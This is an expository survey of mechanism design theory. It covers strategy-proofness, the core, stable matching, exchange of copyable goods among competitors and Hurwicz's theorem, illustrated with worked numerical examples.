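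*Strategy-proof allocation with outside option* (Zhang, 2020) gives another proof, based on a fact about truncation. Under a DSIC mechanism, a trader who truncates at x gets something at least as good as x if and only if they would have by reporting honestly. Otherwise a trader with one of these two rankings would gain by reporting the other. A simplified version of the argument supposes that, under honest reports, the mechanism's choice is worse or better than x for somebody. Some trader must then prefer x to the choice and the choice to their endowment. Otherwise, everyone who prefers x would keep their endowment, and the others would trade only among themselves. Either those others could block x, or x would be a Pareto improvement on the mechanism's choice.

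Suppose the trader in this position truncates their ranking at x. They still can't get anything as good as x, so the mechanism's new choice can't be equivalent to x, and again some trader must prefer x to the choice and the choice to the endowment. This must be a new trader, because the first trader's truncated ranking has nothing between x and the endowment. Each repetition of the step requires another new trader, so the argument eventually requires more traders than there are.

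### What follows for exchange

The theorem's corollary for exchange assumes that traders may have any strict ranking of the bundles they could receive and don't care what others receive. This domain satisfies both assumptions. It contains rankings with a disputed core whenever one trader owns at least two goods and another trader owns something.

The example of Ana and Ben extends to larger markets. Suppose Ana also owns a piano, Ben also owns a drum kit, and a hundred other people own things of their own. In one possible set of rankings, each of the hundred likes their own endowment best, Ana insists on keeping the piano, Ben insists on keeping the drum kit, and Ana and Ben would accept only the two trades they had before. Any other trade would make someone worse off than at the start, so the core again contains exactly two allocations, and Ana and Ben disagree about which is better. No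 mechanism for this larger market can be DSIC, individually rational and Pareto efficient.

Assumption B fails in any domain where extra goods are always welcome. If Ben values the bicycle at 10, the tent at 2 and the guitar at 1, he prefers the bicycle alone to the tent and guitar together. Truncating his ranking at the bicycle trade would put the guitar directly after the bicycle, ahead of the tent and guitar together, so he would have to dislike getting a tent in addition to his guitar. The domain doesn't contain that ranking, so Sonmez's theorem doesn't apply. The direct argument about Ana and Ben still does, because Ben can tell a less extreme lie that has the same effect.

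Sonmez gives another case in which Assumption B fails but the conclusion still holds: colleges admit students and judge each one separately from the rest of the class. A strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational rule then exists only if every college has unlimited places, and in that case the core is single-valued. *Strategy-proofness and essentially single-valued cores revisited* (Ehlers, 2018) gives a different extension, which allows traders to care about what others receive.

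### When agreement within the core is enough

Sonmez's theorem makes agreement about the core necessary whenever the core is nonempty, but is agreement also sufficient? That is, if every possible set of rankings gives an essentially single-valued core, will a mechanism that selects from the core be DSIC?

Sonmez proved that it will if the core is also externally stable, meaning that for every allocation outside the core, some coalition would block it in favour of an allocation inside. Takamiya (2003), in *On strategy-proofness and essentially single-valued cores*, replaced this requirement with a condition on the domain. Suppose a trader's ranking puts y above x, and take any other ranking the trader might have. The domain must contain a mixture of the two rankings with these properties:

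- Whatever was worse than x in the original ranking is still worse than x, and whatever tied with x is no better than x.
- Whatever was worse than y in the other ranking is still worse than y, and whatever tied with y is no better than y.

The domain of all strict rankings of one's own bundles meets this condition because it includes a ranking with y first and x second, which always suffices.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose honesty gives Ana allocation x, lying gives her y, and she truly prefers y. Let her report a mixture of her true and false rankings while everyone else's reports stay the same. With her true ranking, x was in the core. The mixture makes no allocation more attractive relative to x, so no new coalition can block x, and it stays in the core. By the same reasoning, y stays in the core too. Since the core is essentially single-valued, everyone must be indifferent between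 x and y under these reports. The other traders' rankings never changed, so they are truly indifferent. But Ana truly prefers y, so y is a Pareto improvement on x, which is impossible because x was in the core for the true rankings.

The same argument shows that, under Takamiya's condition, no group of traders can make every member better off by misreporting together. This rules out the kind of collusion by which a buyer and seller could raise a sponsor's bill.

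Takamiya also constructed an example to show that some condition on the domain is necessary. Trader 1 owns goods a and b, trader 2 owns c and trader 3 owns d. Besides the endowment, three allocations are feasible:

| Allocation | Trader 1 gets | Trader 2 gets | Trader 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | c and d | a | b |
| y | c and d | b | a |
| z | c | a and b | d |

Trader 2 ranks the allocations x, z, y, endowment, and trader 3 ranks them x, y, endowment, z. Trader 1 has only two possible rankings. If the ranking is z, y, x, endowment, the core contains only x. If it is y, z, endowment, x, the core contains only y. With the first ranking, trader 1 prefers y to x and can get y by reporting the second. The mechanism that selects the core allocation therefore isn't DSIC, even though the core always contains exactly one allocation.

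The core looks free of disputes in this example only because the domain excludes the ranking y, x, z, endowment, which is a suitable mixture of trader 1's rankings. If trader 1 could have this ranking, the core would contain both x and y, and trader 1 would disagree with the others about which was better.

In *Preference revelation games and strong cores of allocation problems with indivisibilities*, Takamiya (2006) combines the two results. If the core is never empty and the domain is rich enough, an individually rational and Pareto efficient mechanism is strategy-proof if and only if the core is essentially single-valued and the mechanism selects from it. This explains the difference between the two markets at the start. When everyone has one good and strict preferences, the strict core contains exactly one allocation. An extra good can create a second core allocation and give someone a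 reason to misreport their preferences.

### Two-sided matching

The same reasoning explains a conflict in markets that don't seem to involve swaps. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, studied how to match members of one group with members of another when both groups have preferences, as when new doctors look for hospital posts. In the simplest version, the marriage problem, each person or institution has at most one partner.

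A matching is stable if nobody would rather be alone than with their partner, and no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they have. This definition is stricter than the one for exchange, because a doctor and a hospital who pair up may leave two former partners worse off. Takagi and Serizawa (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Matching Problems*, use preferences equivalent to these:

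| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
| Doctor 2 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 1 |
| Hospital 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 1 |
| Hospital 2 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |

All four prefer their second choice to having no partner. One stable matching gives both doctors their first choice, and the only other gives both hospitals theirs. If the mechanism selects the doctors' favourite, hospital 1 can claim that doctor 1 is unacceptable. The only stable matching is then the hospitals' favourite, and hospital 1 gets doctor 2. If the mechanism selects the hospitals' favourite, doctor 1 can get hospital 1 by claiming that hospital 2 is unacceptable. So no stable matching mechanism is DSIC. Roth proved this using a similar example with three participants on each side.

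We can apply Sonmez's theorem by treating each participant as owning one good, themselves. An allocation gives each participant either themselves or one partner from the other side, and it is feasible only if partners are assigned to each other. The core of this exchange problem is the set of stable matchings. In the example, the core contains two matchings that the participants disagree about, so no mechanism can be all of DSIC, individually rational and Pareto efficient.

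This is a stronger result than Roth's, since a matching can be individually rational and Pareto efficient without being stable. José Alcalde and Salvador Barberà had proved it in a different way in 1994. To see what it adds, suppose again that hospital 1 claims doctor 1 is unacceptable. A mechanism that doesn't have to be stable could make this lie backfire by matching doctor 2 with hospital 2 and leaving doctor 1 and hospital 1 unmatched. This matching is efficient under the reported preferences, because any change that helped doctor 1 or hospital 1 would take away doctor 2's first choice.

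The two-stage proof deals with this response. Suppose both hospitals claim that their second choices are unacceptable. Only doctor 1 and hospital 2, and doctor 2 and hospital 1, now accept each other, so efficiency requires the mechanism to match both pairs. If only hospital 1 reports honestly, it must still get doctor 2, because otherwise it would do better to lie. Efficiency then requires the mechanism to match doctor 1 with hospital 2. The same matching results if only hospital 2 is honest. If both are honest, each must still get its first choice, because either could secure it by lying. Honest reports must therefore produce the hospitals' favourite matching. Repeating the argument with the doctors shows that honest reports must also produce the doctors' favourite, which is a contradiction.

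This argument shows only that, for at least one set of true preferences, somebody can gain by lying. It doesn't identify that person or those preferences, which may not be the ones in the table.

A matching procedure can remove the incentive to lie for one side of the market. In the procedure David Gale and Lloyd Shapley designed, each doctor applies to their favourite hospital. Each hospital provisionally keeps its best acceptable applicant and rejects the rest, and rejected doctors apply to their next choice until there are no applications left to make. This always produces the stable matching that the doctors like best, and Roth proved that honesty is a dominant strategy for every doctor. Hospitals can still gain by lying, though never by misreporting only their first choice. Similarly, the rule that picks Ana's favourite among the trades Ben accepts gives only Ben a reason to lie.

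Takagi and Serizawa show that strategy-proofness conflicts even with a requirement much weaker than efficiency. They require only that a mechanism match any two participants who are each other's first choice, and leave alone anyone who most wants to be alone. No strategy-proof mechanism can do this when there are at least two participants on each side. In the example above, each participant is the first choice of their own second choice. Anyone left without a partner could therefore get their second choice by claiming it is their first, so a strategy-proof mechanism would have to find everyone a partner. Takagi and Serizawa then show that whichever of the two complete matchings the mechanism selects, there are preferences under which someone can gain by lying.

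They also found a mechanism that is strategy-proof and individually rational and gives everyone their first choice whenever all of those choices are compatible. However, for most sets of preferences it leaves everyone unmatched, even when some people are each other's first choice.

Sonmez derives similar impossibilities for sharing rooms, forming groups and building networks. No rule is strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational when there are at least four people to place in single or double rooms, or at least three people forming groups or networks. Group formation can be modeled as exchange by treating each person as owning permits that let others join them. A group forms when its members exchange permits, and the conflict arises because the core can again contain more than one allocation, which people rank differently.

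## What changes when goods can be copied and the traders compete?

In the examples so far, a trader who gave a good away no longer had it. Datasets and patents are freely replicable, meaning the owner can give someone a copy or a licence and go on using the original. Sharing can still harm the owner when traders compete. For example, a drug company that gives a rival its research data may lose sales to a drug that the rival develops from it. If sharing did no such harm, everyone could copy everything.

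Yang and Kandasamy's model, published in March 2026, describes competitors who swap copies without using money. Each trader starts with some of a finite number of indivisible goods, and several traders may hold the same one. If trader i ends up with nᵢ goods, i's utility is

uᵢ = nᵢ − Σ βᵢⱼ nⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the other traders j. The competition level βᵢⱼ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and is the same in both directions. Every good a trader holds adds 1 to their utility, and every good a competitor holds subtracts the competition level between them, wherever the competitor got it.

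In a pairwise exchange, two traders each give the other a copy of a good they held at the start. If both lacked what they receive, each gains 1 from their own new good and loses β from the other's, for a net gain of 1 − β. Since β is below 1, any two traders who can offer each other something new will want to swap. Each trader outside the swap loses the sum of their competition levels with the two.

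Traders can't pass on copies they have received, a restriction common in real data-sharing and licensing agreements. Yang and Kandasamy argue that a planner can realistically know what each trader holds and how strongly the traders compete. For example, a laboratory's publications show which datasets it has, and patent ownership is on public record.

The planner can propose several exchanges in a round, and each takes place only if both parties accept. Later proposals can depend on all earlier answers, but the planner may not propose an exchange again after someone has refused it. The protocol ends when the planner proposes nothing. As before, a protocol is DSIC if accepting every proposal is a dominant strategy for each trader. It is stable if the only mutually beneficial exchanges left when it ends are ones that someone has already refused.

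This version of stability doesn't include individual rationality, which needs a new definition here. If Ana and Ben swap, a competitor who has nothing to gain from either of them ends up worse off than at the start. The planner could protect the competitor only by never proposing the swap, but Ana and Ben would then make it privately. Yang and Kandasamy therefore compare a trader's utility with what it would be if that trader stayed out while the others traded. Their impossibility theorem doesn't use this condition, so DSIC and stability conflict even without it.

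### Four laboratories and two datasets

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan now run competing laboratories. Ana and Cara each hold dataset 1, and Ben and Dan each hold dataset 2. The proof depends only on the order of the first four competition levels below, so other numbers that keep this order would also work.

| Pair | Competition level | Can they trade? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.1 | Yes |
| Ben and Cara | 0.2 | Yes |
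| Cara and Dan | 0.3 | Yes |
| Ana and Dan | 0.4 | Yes |
| Ana and Cara, Ben and Dan | 0.25 | No, they hold the same dataset |

Each person lacks one dataset and could get it from either of two others. They would rather trade with whichever of the two competes with them less, because the person they trade with also gains a dataset. Ana prefers Ben to Dan, Ben prefers Ana to Cara, Cara prefers Ben to Dan, and Dan prefers Cara to Ana.

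We can draw any protocol for these four as a tree. The root is the set of exchanges that the planner proposes in the first round, each branch is a combination of answers, and the node at the end of a branch is what the planner proposes next. The tree is finite because there are only four possible exchanges and the planner can't keep repeating them. Many trees are possible, but a stable protocol can be DSIC only if it avoids two mistakes.

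The planner must not offer anyone the same dataset twice. Suppose the planner proposes both Ana–Ben and Ben–Cara in the first round, Ana and Cara accept everything, and Dan refuses everything. If Ben accepts both offers, he gets dataset 1 twice, which is no better than getting it once, and both of his partners get dataset 2. He would do better to refuse Cara, who then can't get dataset 2 from anyone. He would also do better to refuse her if the planner proposed Ben–Cara after he had already traded with Ana.

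The planner must also not offer anyone the stronger competitor first. Yang and Kandasamy call this pattern an inversion pair. For example, a planner might start by proposing Ana–Ben and Cara–Dan together, which would give everyone both datasets in one round. But suppose Ana refuses everything while Ben and Dan accept everything. If Cara accepts Dan's dataset, her utility is 2 − 0.25 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.95. If she refuses, the Ben–Cara exchange would still benefit both parties, and neither has refused it, so a stable protocol must propose it before ending. Cara then gets the dataset from Ben, and her utility is 2 − 0.25 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.05.

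Stability makes it safe for Cara to turn Dan down. If the planner could stop after her refusal, Cara would have to take what she was offered.

The same argument rules out every first round except one:

| The planner first proposes | Who gains by refusing, and why | When this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ben–Cara, with or without Ana–Dan | Ben, who can then trade with Ana | Dan refuses everything |
| Ana–Dan alone | Ana, who can then trade with Ben | Cara refuses everything |
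| Cara–Dan, with or without Ana–Ben | Cara, who can then trade with Ben | Ana refuses everything |

The planner must therefore begin with Ana–Ben alone. If they accept, only Cara–Dan remains. If the exchange fails, the next proposal can't be Cara–Dan, because Cara would rather wait for Ben. It can't include Ana–Dan either, because Dan would rather wait for Cara and would gain by doing so if Ben refused everything. The planner must therefore propose Ben–Cara next. If Ben and Cara accept, the planner proposes Ana–Dan. Otherwise the planner proposes Cara–Dan, and then Ana–Dan if that fails too. The only possible protocol thus proposes exchanges one at a time, in order of increasing competition.

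This protocol isn't DSIC either. Suppose Ana accepts Ben but refuses Dan, while Cara and Dan accept every proposal. If Ben also accepts every proposal, he trades with Ana, Cara trades with Dan, and everyone ends up with both datasets. Ben's utility is 2 − 2 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.25) = 0.9. If he refuses Ana and waits for Cara, the planner next proposes a trade between Ana and Dan, which Ana refuses. Only Ben and Cara then have both datasets, so Ben's utility is 2 − 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.25 = 1.25. Accepting every proposal is therefore not a dominant strategy for Ben, and no stable protocol is DSIC.

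A planner who tracked refusals might try to punish Ben by proposing Cara–Dan next, leaving him without a partner. But Ben is still willing to trade with Cara, and Ana is still unwilling to trade with Dan. Cara would therefore gain by refusing Dan, as before, and the planner would then have to propose Ben–Cara to satisfy stability.

### How much does the proof depend on?

When goods can be copied, the conflict depends on competition. Suppose all the competition levels were zero, which the model excludes. The planner could propose all four exchanges at once and then stop. Each trader's utility would be the number of datasets they held, so accepting an offer could never lower it, and with only one round nobody could react to anyone's answers. Every exchange would either take place or be refused, so the protocol would be stable as well as DSIC. The same protocol works for any number of traders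 and goods. Without competition, copying therefore removes the conflict that arises when Ana can't give away her bicycle and keep it.

However, even very weak competition brings the conflict back. If we divide every competition level in the example by a thousand, their order and the proof stay the same, but less is at stake. Ben's gain from refusing Ana is the sum of his competition levels with Ana and Dan, so it falls from 0.35 to 0.00035.

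The theorem also depends on how strictly we define a dominant strategy. When traders report simultaneously, nobody's report can respond to anyone else's lie. In a protocol with several rounds, Yang and Kandasamy require accepting to be best even if the others base their answers on what has happened so far. This makes the conflict much easier to prove. Without Dan, Ben's only possible partners are Ana and Cara. The planner can't propose both exchanges at once, so suppose Ana–Ben comes first. Ana refuses whatever happens, and Cara accepts Ben only if he has refused Ana. Ben then gets nothing if he accepts every proposal, but gets dataset 1 if he refuses Ana. The same argument works if Ben–Cara comes first, and for any positive competition levels.

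The proof with four laboratories holds even if we reject strategies like Cara's as absurd, because the other traders in it follow fixed lists of the people they will accept. If we allow only fixed lists, the conflict disappears with three laboratories, since a planner who offers Ben the weaker competitor first gives everyone good reason to accept. It also disappears with four laboratories that all compete equally, because nobody has a preferred partner to wait for. The planner can then propose Ana–Ben and Cara–Dan together, and propose the other two exchanges only if both of these fail. The four-laboratory theorem therefore holds under a weaker definition of DSIC, but only when the laboratories do not all compete equally.

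Even the fixed lists are hard to explain as sensible behaviour. By refusing Dan in the last round, Ana gives up a gain of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Refusing would make sense only if their competition level were above 1, which the model rules out. If she accepted, Ben would get 0.9 whether or not he had refused her. In the markets of the earlier sections, any report a trader might face could be someone's honest preference. Here the planner knows that every exchange in the surviving protocol would benefit both parties, so the theorem shows that accepting isn't safe against people who act against their own interests. This is a reason to require something weaker than DSIC here, as Yang and Kandasamy go on to do.

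Two other assumptions matter less. All goods are equally valuable in the model, but a model that also allowed unequal values would still contain this example. Allowing traders to pass on copies wouldn't help either, because anyone who has received a dataset in this example already has both and has nothing left to gain. Yang and Kandasamy expect that passing on copies would complicate incentives when there are more goods. A trader would be reluctant to accept a widely held good, because it is of little use in later swaps, and reluctant to share a scarce one, because that would help the recipient to trade.

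### Stable outcomes that leave everyone worse off

In the example with four laboratories, complete sharing is good for everyone. It doubles each trader's holdings and so doubles each utility, from 0.45 to 0.9 in Ben's case. With stronger competition, trade can instead make everyone worse off. Yang and Kandasamy give an example in which three traders each hold a different good and every competition level is 0.9. Suppose they are Ana, Ben and Cara, and they make one swap at a time:

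| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| After Ana and Ben swap | −0.7 | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| After Ana and Cara swap | −0.6 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| After Ben and Cara swap | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.4 |

Each swap raises both parties' payoffs by 0.1 and lowers the third trader's by 1.8. The final allocation is the only stable one, but every trader prefers the initial allocation. A mechanism that forbade all trade would be DSIC, Pareto efficient and individually rational in the ordinary sense, but not stable.

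If everyone receives one extra good, trader i's utility changes by 1 minus the sum of i's competition levels. If that sum is at least 1 for every trader, as in this example, where it is 1.8, no amount of sharing can be a Pareto improvement on the starting allocation. Suppose the trader who gains the fewest goods gains q. Everyone else gains at least q, so this trader is no better off than if everyone had gained exactly q, which would have brought no benefit. If anyone else gains more than q, this trader is strictly worse off than at the start.

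When the sum is below 1 for every trader, an equal increase helps them all, but a stable allocation can still be inefficient. In another of Yang and Kandasamy's examples, three traders share nine goods until each lacks exactly one. Trader i lacks a good that only k can supply, k lacks one that only j can supply, and j lacks one that only i can supply. No two traders can help each other, so the allocation is stable. A three-way exchange would give each trader the missing good and make them all better off. The inefficiency arises because the definition of stability covers only swaps between pairs, as it did with the three traders who each held their second choice.

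### What should a coalition expect from outsiders?

Yang and Kandasamy reject the core for this model, although it might seem to prevent harmful trade by letting groups refuse an allocation that leaves all their members worse off. In their example, four traders each hold a different good and all competition levels are 0.9. Complete sharing, the only stable outcome, gives each trader 4 − 12 × 0.9 = −6.8. If three of them shared only among themselves, each of the three would get −3.3, and if only two did so, each of the two would get −1.6. These groups gain only because there is less sharing overall, and their members have no reason to trade only within the group, since any of them could gain by also swapping with someone outside it.

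The figure of −1.6 assumes that the other two traders do nothing. If those two also swapped with each other, the first two would get 2 − 6 × 0.9 = −3.4, which is worse than the −1.7 everyone had at the start. Whether two traders should break away from an agreement not to trade therefore depends on what they expect the others to do.

Theorists of exchange with externalities define the core differently depending on how a coalition expects outsiders to respond when it deviates. Ehlers studies the individually rational core, or IR-core, in which a coalition expects everyone outside it to go back to their endowments. Hong and Park also consider coalitions that expect outsiders to carry on with their existing trades where they can. Fonseca-Mairena and Triossi, in *Expectations, cores, and strategy-proofness under externalities*, treat these as special cases of a general model. Its extremes are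 optimistic coalitions, which act as if they could choose what outsiders do, and prudent coalitions, which deviate only if they would gain however outsiders reacted. Prudent coalitions block less often, so their core is larger.

Neither the IR-core nor the prudent core matches stability in the four-trader example. The IR-core, in which coalitions expect outsiders to keep only their endowments, is empty. Whatever the four traders share, at least two of them get less than −1.6, and those two could secure −1.6 by breaking away. The prudent core contains the allocation in which nobody trades, although any two traders would want to trade with each other if the other two still did not trade. Complete sharing is in neither core because all four traders would gain by undoing it.

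These cores were meant for extending Sonmez's theorem about traders who report private preferences, not for protocols. Ehlers proves that the theorem's conclusion also holds for the IR-core whenever that core is nonempty, but doesn't extend to larger cores under the same assumptions. According to Fonseca-Mairena and Triossi, both theorems assume that a trader who keeps their own goods doesn't care what the others do. Competitors violate this assumption. Cara kept her dataset while Ana and Ben swapped theirs, and she lost 1.8.

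Fonseca-Mairena and Triossi replace it with a condition on the domain of preferences. If a trader likes an allocation x at least as much as the endowment, the domain must also include a ranking for that trader that moves the endowment to just below x and strictly above everything else that was worse than x. When everyone reports such a ranking, an individually rational mechanism can choose only the endowment or something that everyone likes at least as much as x. If the mechanism is also efficient, it can choose the endowment only when everyone thinks it is as good as x. The traders then switch to honest reports one at a time, as in the earlier proof.

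A strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational mechanism can exist only if every trader is indifferent among *all* the efficient and individually rational allocations. This conclusion is stronger than Sonmez's because it also covers allocations that aren't in any core. The goods in this model can't be copied, although one could represent copying by treating each permission to copy as a separate good, like the permits to join a group.

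Externalities also undo some of the positive results for matching. Without them, the procedure in which doctors apply to hospitals makes honesty a dominant strategy for the doctors. Fonseca-Mairena and Triossi (2019), in *Incentives and Implementation in Marriage Markets with Externalities*, prove that no stable mechanism makes honesty a dominant strategy for either side once people care about other couples. *The Strong Effects of Weak Externalities on School Choice* shows that even mild externalities can be enough. When students care about their classmates' placements but put their own school first, the stable matchings are the same as if they cared only about their own school, yet in some cases no stable mechanism is strategy-proof.

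But the conflict isn't inevitable when people care about others. Fonseca-Mairena and Triossi also prove a converse, that if the core for some kind of expectation is always nonempty and essentially single-valued, selecting from it is strategy-proof under conditions like Takamiya's. They apply this to group formation when people care first about their own group and only then about the others. A strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational mechanism exists if the possible groups overlap very little. *Coalition formation problems with externalities* shows that limiting the overlap isn't enough without such a restriction on preferences, because several ways to form groups can then be stable.

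### An earlier model of copyable goods

*Digital Good Exchange* (Fang, Tang and Zuo, 2016) studies the sharing of freely replicable goods without money when traders harm one another by acquiring them. In its model, each trader owns one good and keeps it after sharing it, and a good is worth less to each holder when more people have it. Ten years later, Yang and Kandasamy nonetheless wrote that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had directly addressed this kind of problem.

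For instance, the value of a dataset might be divided by the number of people who hold it. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a dataset that, if only one person held it, would be worth 1 to its owner and 3 to the other. If they share, each gets 1/2 + 3/2 = 2, so both gain. If they valued each other's data at only 0.5, sharing would leave each with 0.75, so they would refuse.

Fang and colleagues first analyse a game based on data-sharing websites, where anyone who joins must share their own good with other members who want it. Nobody joining is always an equilibrium, and sometimes it is the only one without randomization. Suppose Ana always joins. Ben gains 1 from Ana's data but loses 2 if Cara gets his. Cara gains 2 from Ben's data but loses 1 by sharing hers with Ana. If Ben joins, Cara joins too, which makes Ben leave. Cara then has no reason to stay, and once she leaves, Ben wants to come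 back. Deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium in which anyone joins is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case.

They then design a mechanism that is DSIC and individually rational. The planner draws the terms of exchange at random without looking at the reports, and the exchange goes ahead only if, according to the reports, nobody would be worse off. The terms can include lotteries, so Ben might get a copy of Ana's data only some of the time. A report can affect only whether the exchange happens, so nobody can gain by lying. When two traders each value their own goods at 1 and the other's at up to M, the mechanism guarantees an expected total utility of roughly 1/ln M times that of the best individually rational allocation. No other way of drawing the terms would guarantee much more.

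This mechanism works like a randomly drawn posted price and misses some worthwhile exchanges for the same reason. Fang and colleagues don't require stability, so their mechanism doesn't contradict Yang and Kandasamy's theorem. Their traders are also harmed in a different way. Copying a good lowers its value only to the people who hold it, so Cara wouldn't mind if Ana and Ben swapped data she didn't have. Yang and Kandasamy's claim to be first is therefore too broad, but it holds for pairwise exchanges between traders who lose whenever a competitor gains, and for the proof that stability and DSIC conflict in that setting.

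## How does the result relate to Hurwicz's theorem on divisible goods?

Hurwicz's 1972 theorem is about goods that traders can divide as finely as they like, such as rice or oil. It involves no money and no copying. In *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018) trace Hurwicz's work on mechanisms to a debate about whether socialism was viable. Much of that debate concerned whether a central authority could learn what many separate people knew and use it to reach a Pareto efficient outcome. Economists had mostly studied the outcomes of one institution, the competitive market. Hurwicz instead started from the properties an outcome should have and asked whether any mechanism could achieve them.

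*Inefficiency of strategy-proof rules for pure exchange economies* (Serizawa, 2002) describes Hurwicz's theorem as showing that no mechanism for exchange between two traders with two goods is DSIC, individually rational and Pareto efficient if the domain contains a wide enough class of classical preferences. Preferences are classical if they are continuous and the trader always prefers more to less and mixtures to extremes.

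### Rice and beans in a box

Suppose Ana has 3 kilos of rice and 1 kilo of beans, and Ben has 1 kilo of rice and 3 kilos of beans. Both traders get utility xy from a bundle (x, y) of x kilos of rice and y kilos of beans. Each starts with a utility of 3 and would prefer the balanced bundle (2, 2), which gives a utility of 4.

An Edgeworth box shows every possible allocation in one diagram. Here it is a square with sides of length 4, the total amount of each good. A point's distance from the left side is Ana's rice, and its distance from the bottom is her beans. Ben gets the rest, so his rice is the distance from the right side and his beans are the distance from the top. The endowment is the point (3, 1). One curve through it joins the allocations that Ana likes exactly as much as the endowment, and another does the same for Ben. Every point in the lens-shaped area between these curves is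 better for both traders than the endowment.

We find the efficient allocations by comparing how many beans each trader would give up for a little more rice. With utility xy, this rate is y/x kilos of beans per kilo of rice. At the endowment, Ana's rate is 1/3 and Ben's is 3, so both gain if Ana sells a little rice at any rate in between. Such trades remain possible until the two rates are equal, which requires y/x = (4 − y)/(4 − x), or y = x. The efficient allocations therefore lie on the diagonal, called the contract curve, where Ana gets (t, t) and Ben gets (4 − t, 4 − t).

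Individual rationality requires t² ≥ 3 for Ana and (4 − t)² ≥ 3 for Ben, so the stable allocations are those with t between 1.732 and 2.268. Ana wants t as high as possible, and Ben wants it as low as possible. A competitive market would lead to t = 2, because at a price of one kilo of beans per kilo of rice, Ana wants to sell as much rice as Ben wants to buy.

### A profitable lie for every stable allocation

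Suppose Ana reports the utility 1.5x + y. She is claiming that a kilo of rice is always worth 1.5 kilos of beans to her, however much of each she has. If Ben is honest, a stable mechanism must respond as follows:

1. For the allocation to be efficient given the reports, Ben's rate must also be 1.5. This means that 4 − y = 1.5(4 − x), or y = 1.5x − 2. (There are other efficient allocations under this report, but they leave Ana with no beans and at most 1.33 kilos of rice, which she would refuse.)
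2. Ana's endowment has a reported utility of 1.5 × 3 + 1 = 5.5, so individual rationality requires 1.5x + y ≥ 5.5. Substituting for y gives 3x − 2 ≥ 5.5, so x is at least 2.5 and y is at least 1.75.
3. Ana's true utility is therefore at least 2.5 × 1.75 = 4.375.

Ana gets t² if she is honest, so she gains from the lie whenever t is below 2.092. By symmetry, Ben can guarantee himself 4.375 by reporting x + 1.5y, so he gains from this lie whenever t is above 1.908. Every value of t is below 2.092 or above 1.908, so at least one trader gains by lying whichever stable allocation the mechanism chooses. When t is between 1.908 and 2.092, as it is at the market outcome, either trader could gain by lying while the other is honest.

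Ana's lie works like a monopolist's high price. At t = 2 she sells a kilo of rice for a kilo of beans. If she lies and the mechanism picks the stable allocation that is worst for her, she sells half a kilo of rice for 0.75 kilos of beans, which is less rice at a better price. This allocation is efficient only for the reported preferences. Ana's true rate is now 0.7 and Ben's is 1.5, so both would gain if she sold more rice.

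Ana gains from lying only if Ben doesn't lie too. If both lie, Ana appears to care more about rice and Ben more about beans, although these are the goods they already have most of. A stable mechanism would then move rice from Ben to Ana and beans from Ana to Ben. Ana would end up with at least 3.67 kilos of rice and at most 0.33 kilos of beans, and neither trader's true utility could exceed 1.34. This is a bad trade, whereas lying about their indivisible goods only made them miss a good one.

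The argument needs only two possible utilities for each trader. If the domain excludes linear preferences like 1.5x + y because they don't favour mixtures, a slightly curved version also works. The lie guarantees Ana 4.375, and anything above 4 would rule out every value of t.

### Giving up individual rationality

Individual rationality limits how a mechanism can respond to a lie, since it must always leave Ana with something she claims to like at least as much as her endowment. Without this requirement, a mechanism can be DSIC and efficient by giving Ana all the rice and beans whatever anyone reports. Such a mechanism is dictatorial, and one might hope that a fairer mechanism could also be DSIC and efficient.

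Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin weakened individual rationality in 1979 and still found a conflict. In *Inefficiency of Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms in Pure Exchange Economies* (1990), Zhou then proved that with two traders and any number of divisible goods, every efficient DSIC mechanism is dictatorial. Hurwicz's theorem follows, because giving everything to one trader takes away the other's endowment, which violates individual rationality. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also implies dictatorship, but it allows people to rank outcomes in any order, while Zhou assumes that traders always want more of every good.

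Zhou allowed all classical preferences. Schummer (1997), in *Strategy-proof Allocation for Restricted Economic Domains*, reached the same conclusion for much smaller domains, including one in which every trader has linear preferences. With two goods, the proof is short. Suppose each trader's utility is kx + y, where x is kilos of rice and y is kilos of beans. Each trader then reports only k, the value of a kilo of rice in kilos of beans.

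1. If Ana's number is higher than Ben's, efficiency requires that Ana have no beans or Ben have no rice, since otherwise they could both gain by swapping some of her beans for some of his rice. In the box, these allocations form a path along the bottom and up the right side. Moving along the path gives Ana more and Ben less, whatever their numbers are. If Ana could move the outcome along the path by changing her number, she would report whichever number took her furthest. So as long as her number stays above Ben's, the outcome can't depend on it, and by the same reasoning it can't depend on Ben's number either. Call this single outcome *a*.
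2. If Ben's number is higher, the efficient allocations run up the left side and along the top. The same argument shows that the mechanism always selects a single outcome from this path. Call it *b*.
3. Now suppose both traders have the same true number, and the domain also contains a higher one and a lower one. Either trader could get *a* or *b* by reporting one of those, so each must like the honest outcome at least as much as both. But because they value the goods identically, their utilities add up to the same total in every allocation, and one can only gain what the other loses. Both must therefore be indifferent between the honest outcome, *a* and *b*.
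4. Two different bundles can have equal value for at most one value of k. If step 3 applies to two values, *a* and *b* must be the same allocation. The two paths meet only at the corners of the box where one trader has everything, so that trader gets everything whenever the numbers differ. When the numbers are equal, the same trader could get everything by reporting a different number, so an honest report must also give them everything.

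Step 3 needs two numbers that are neither the highest nor the lowest, so four possible numbers are enough for the conflict. Schummer shows by example that three are not. Suppose the numbers are 1/2, 1 and 2, and the box contains 4 kilos of each good. The mechanism gives Ana all the rice and Ben all the beans unless Ben's number is higher than Ana's, in which case it gives Ben the rice and Ana the beans. This is efficient, and neither trader can gain by lying. If Ana owned all the rice at the start and Ben all the beans, the mechanism would also be individually rational. It would be a posted price of one kilo for one kilo, with trade going ahead whenever it could benefit one trader without harming the other.

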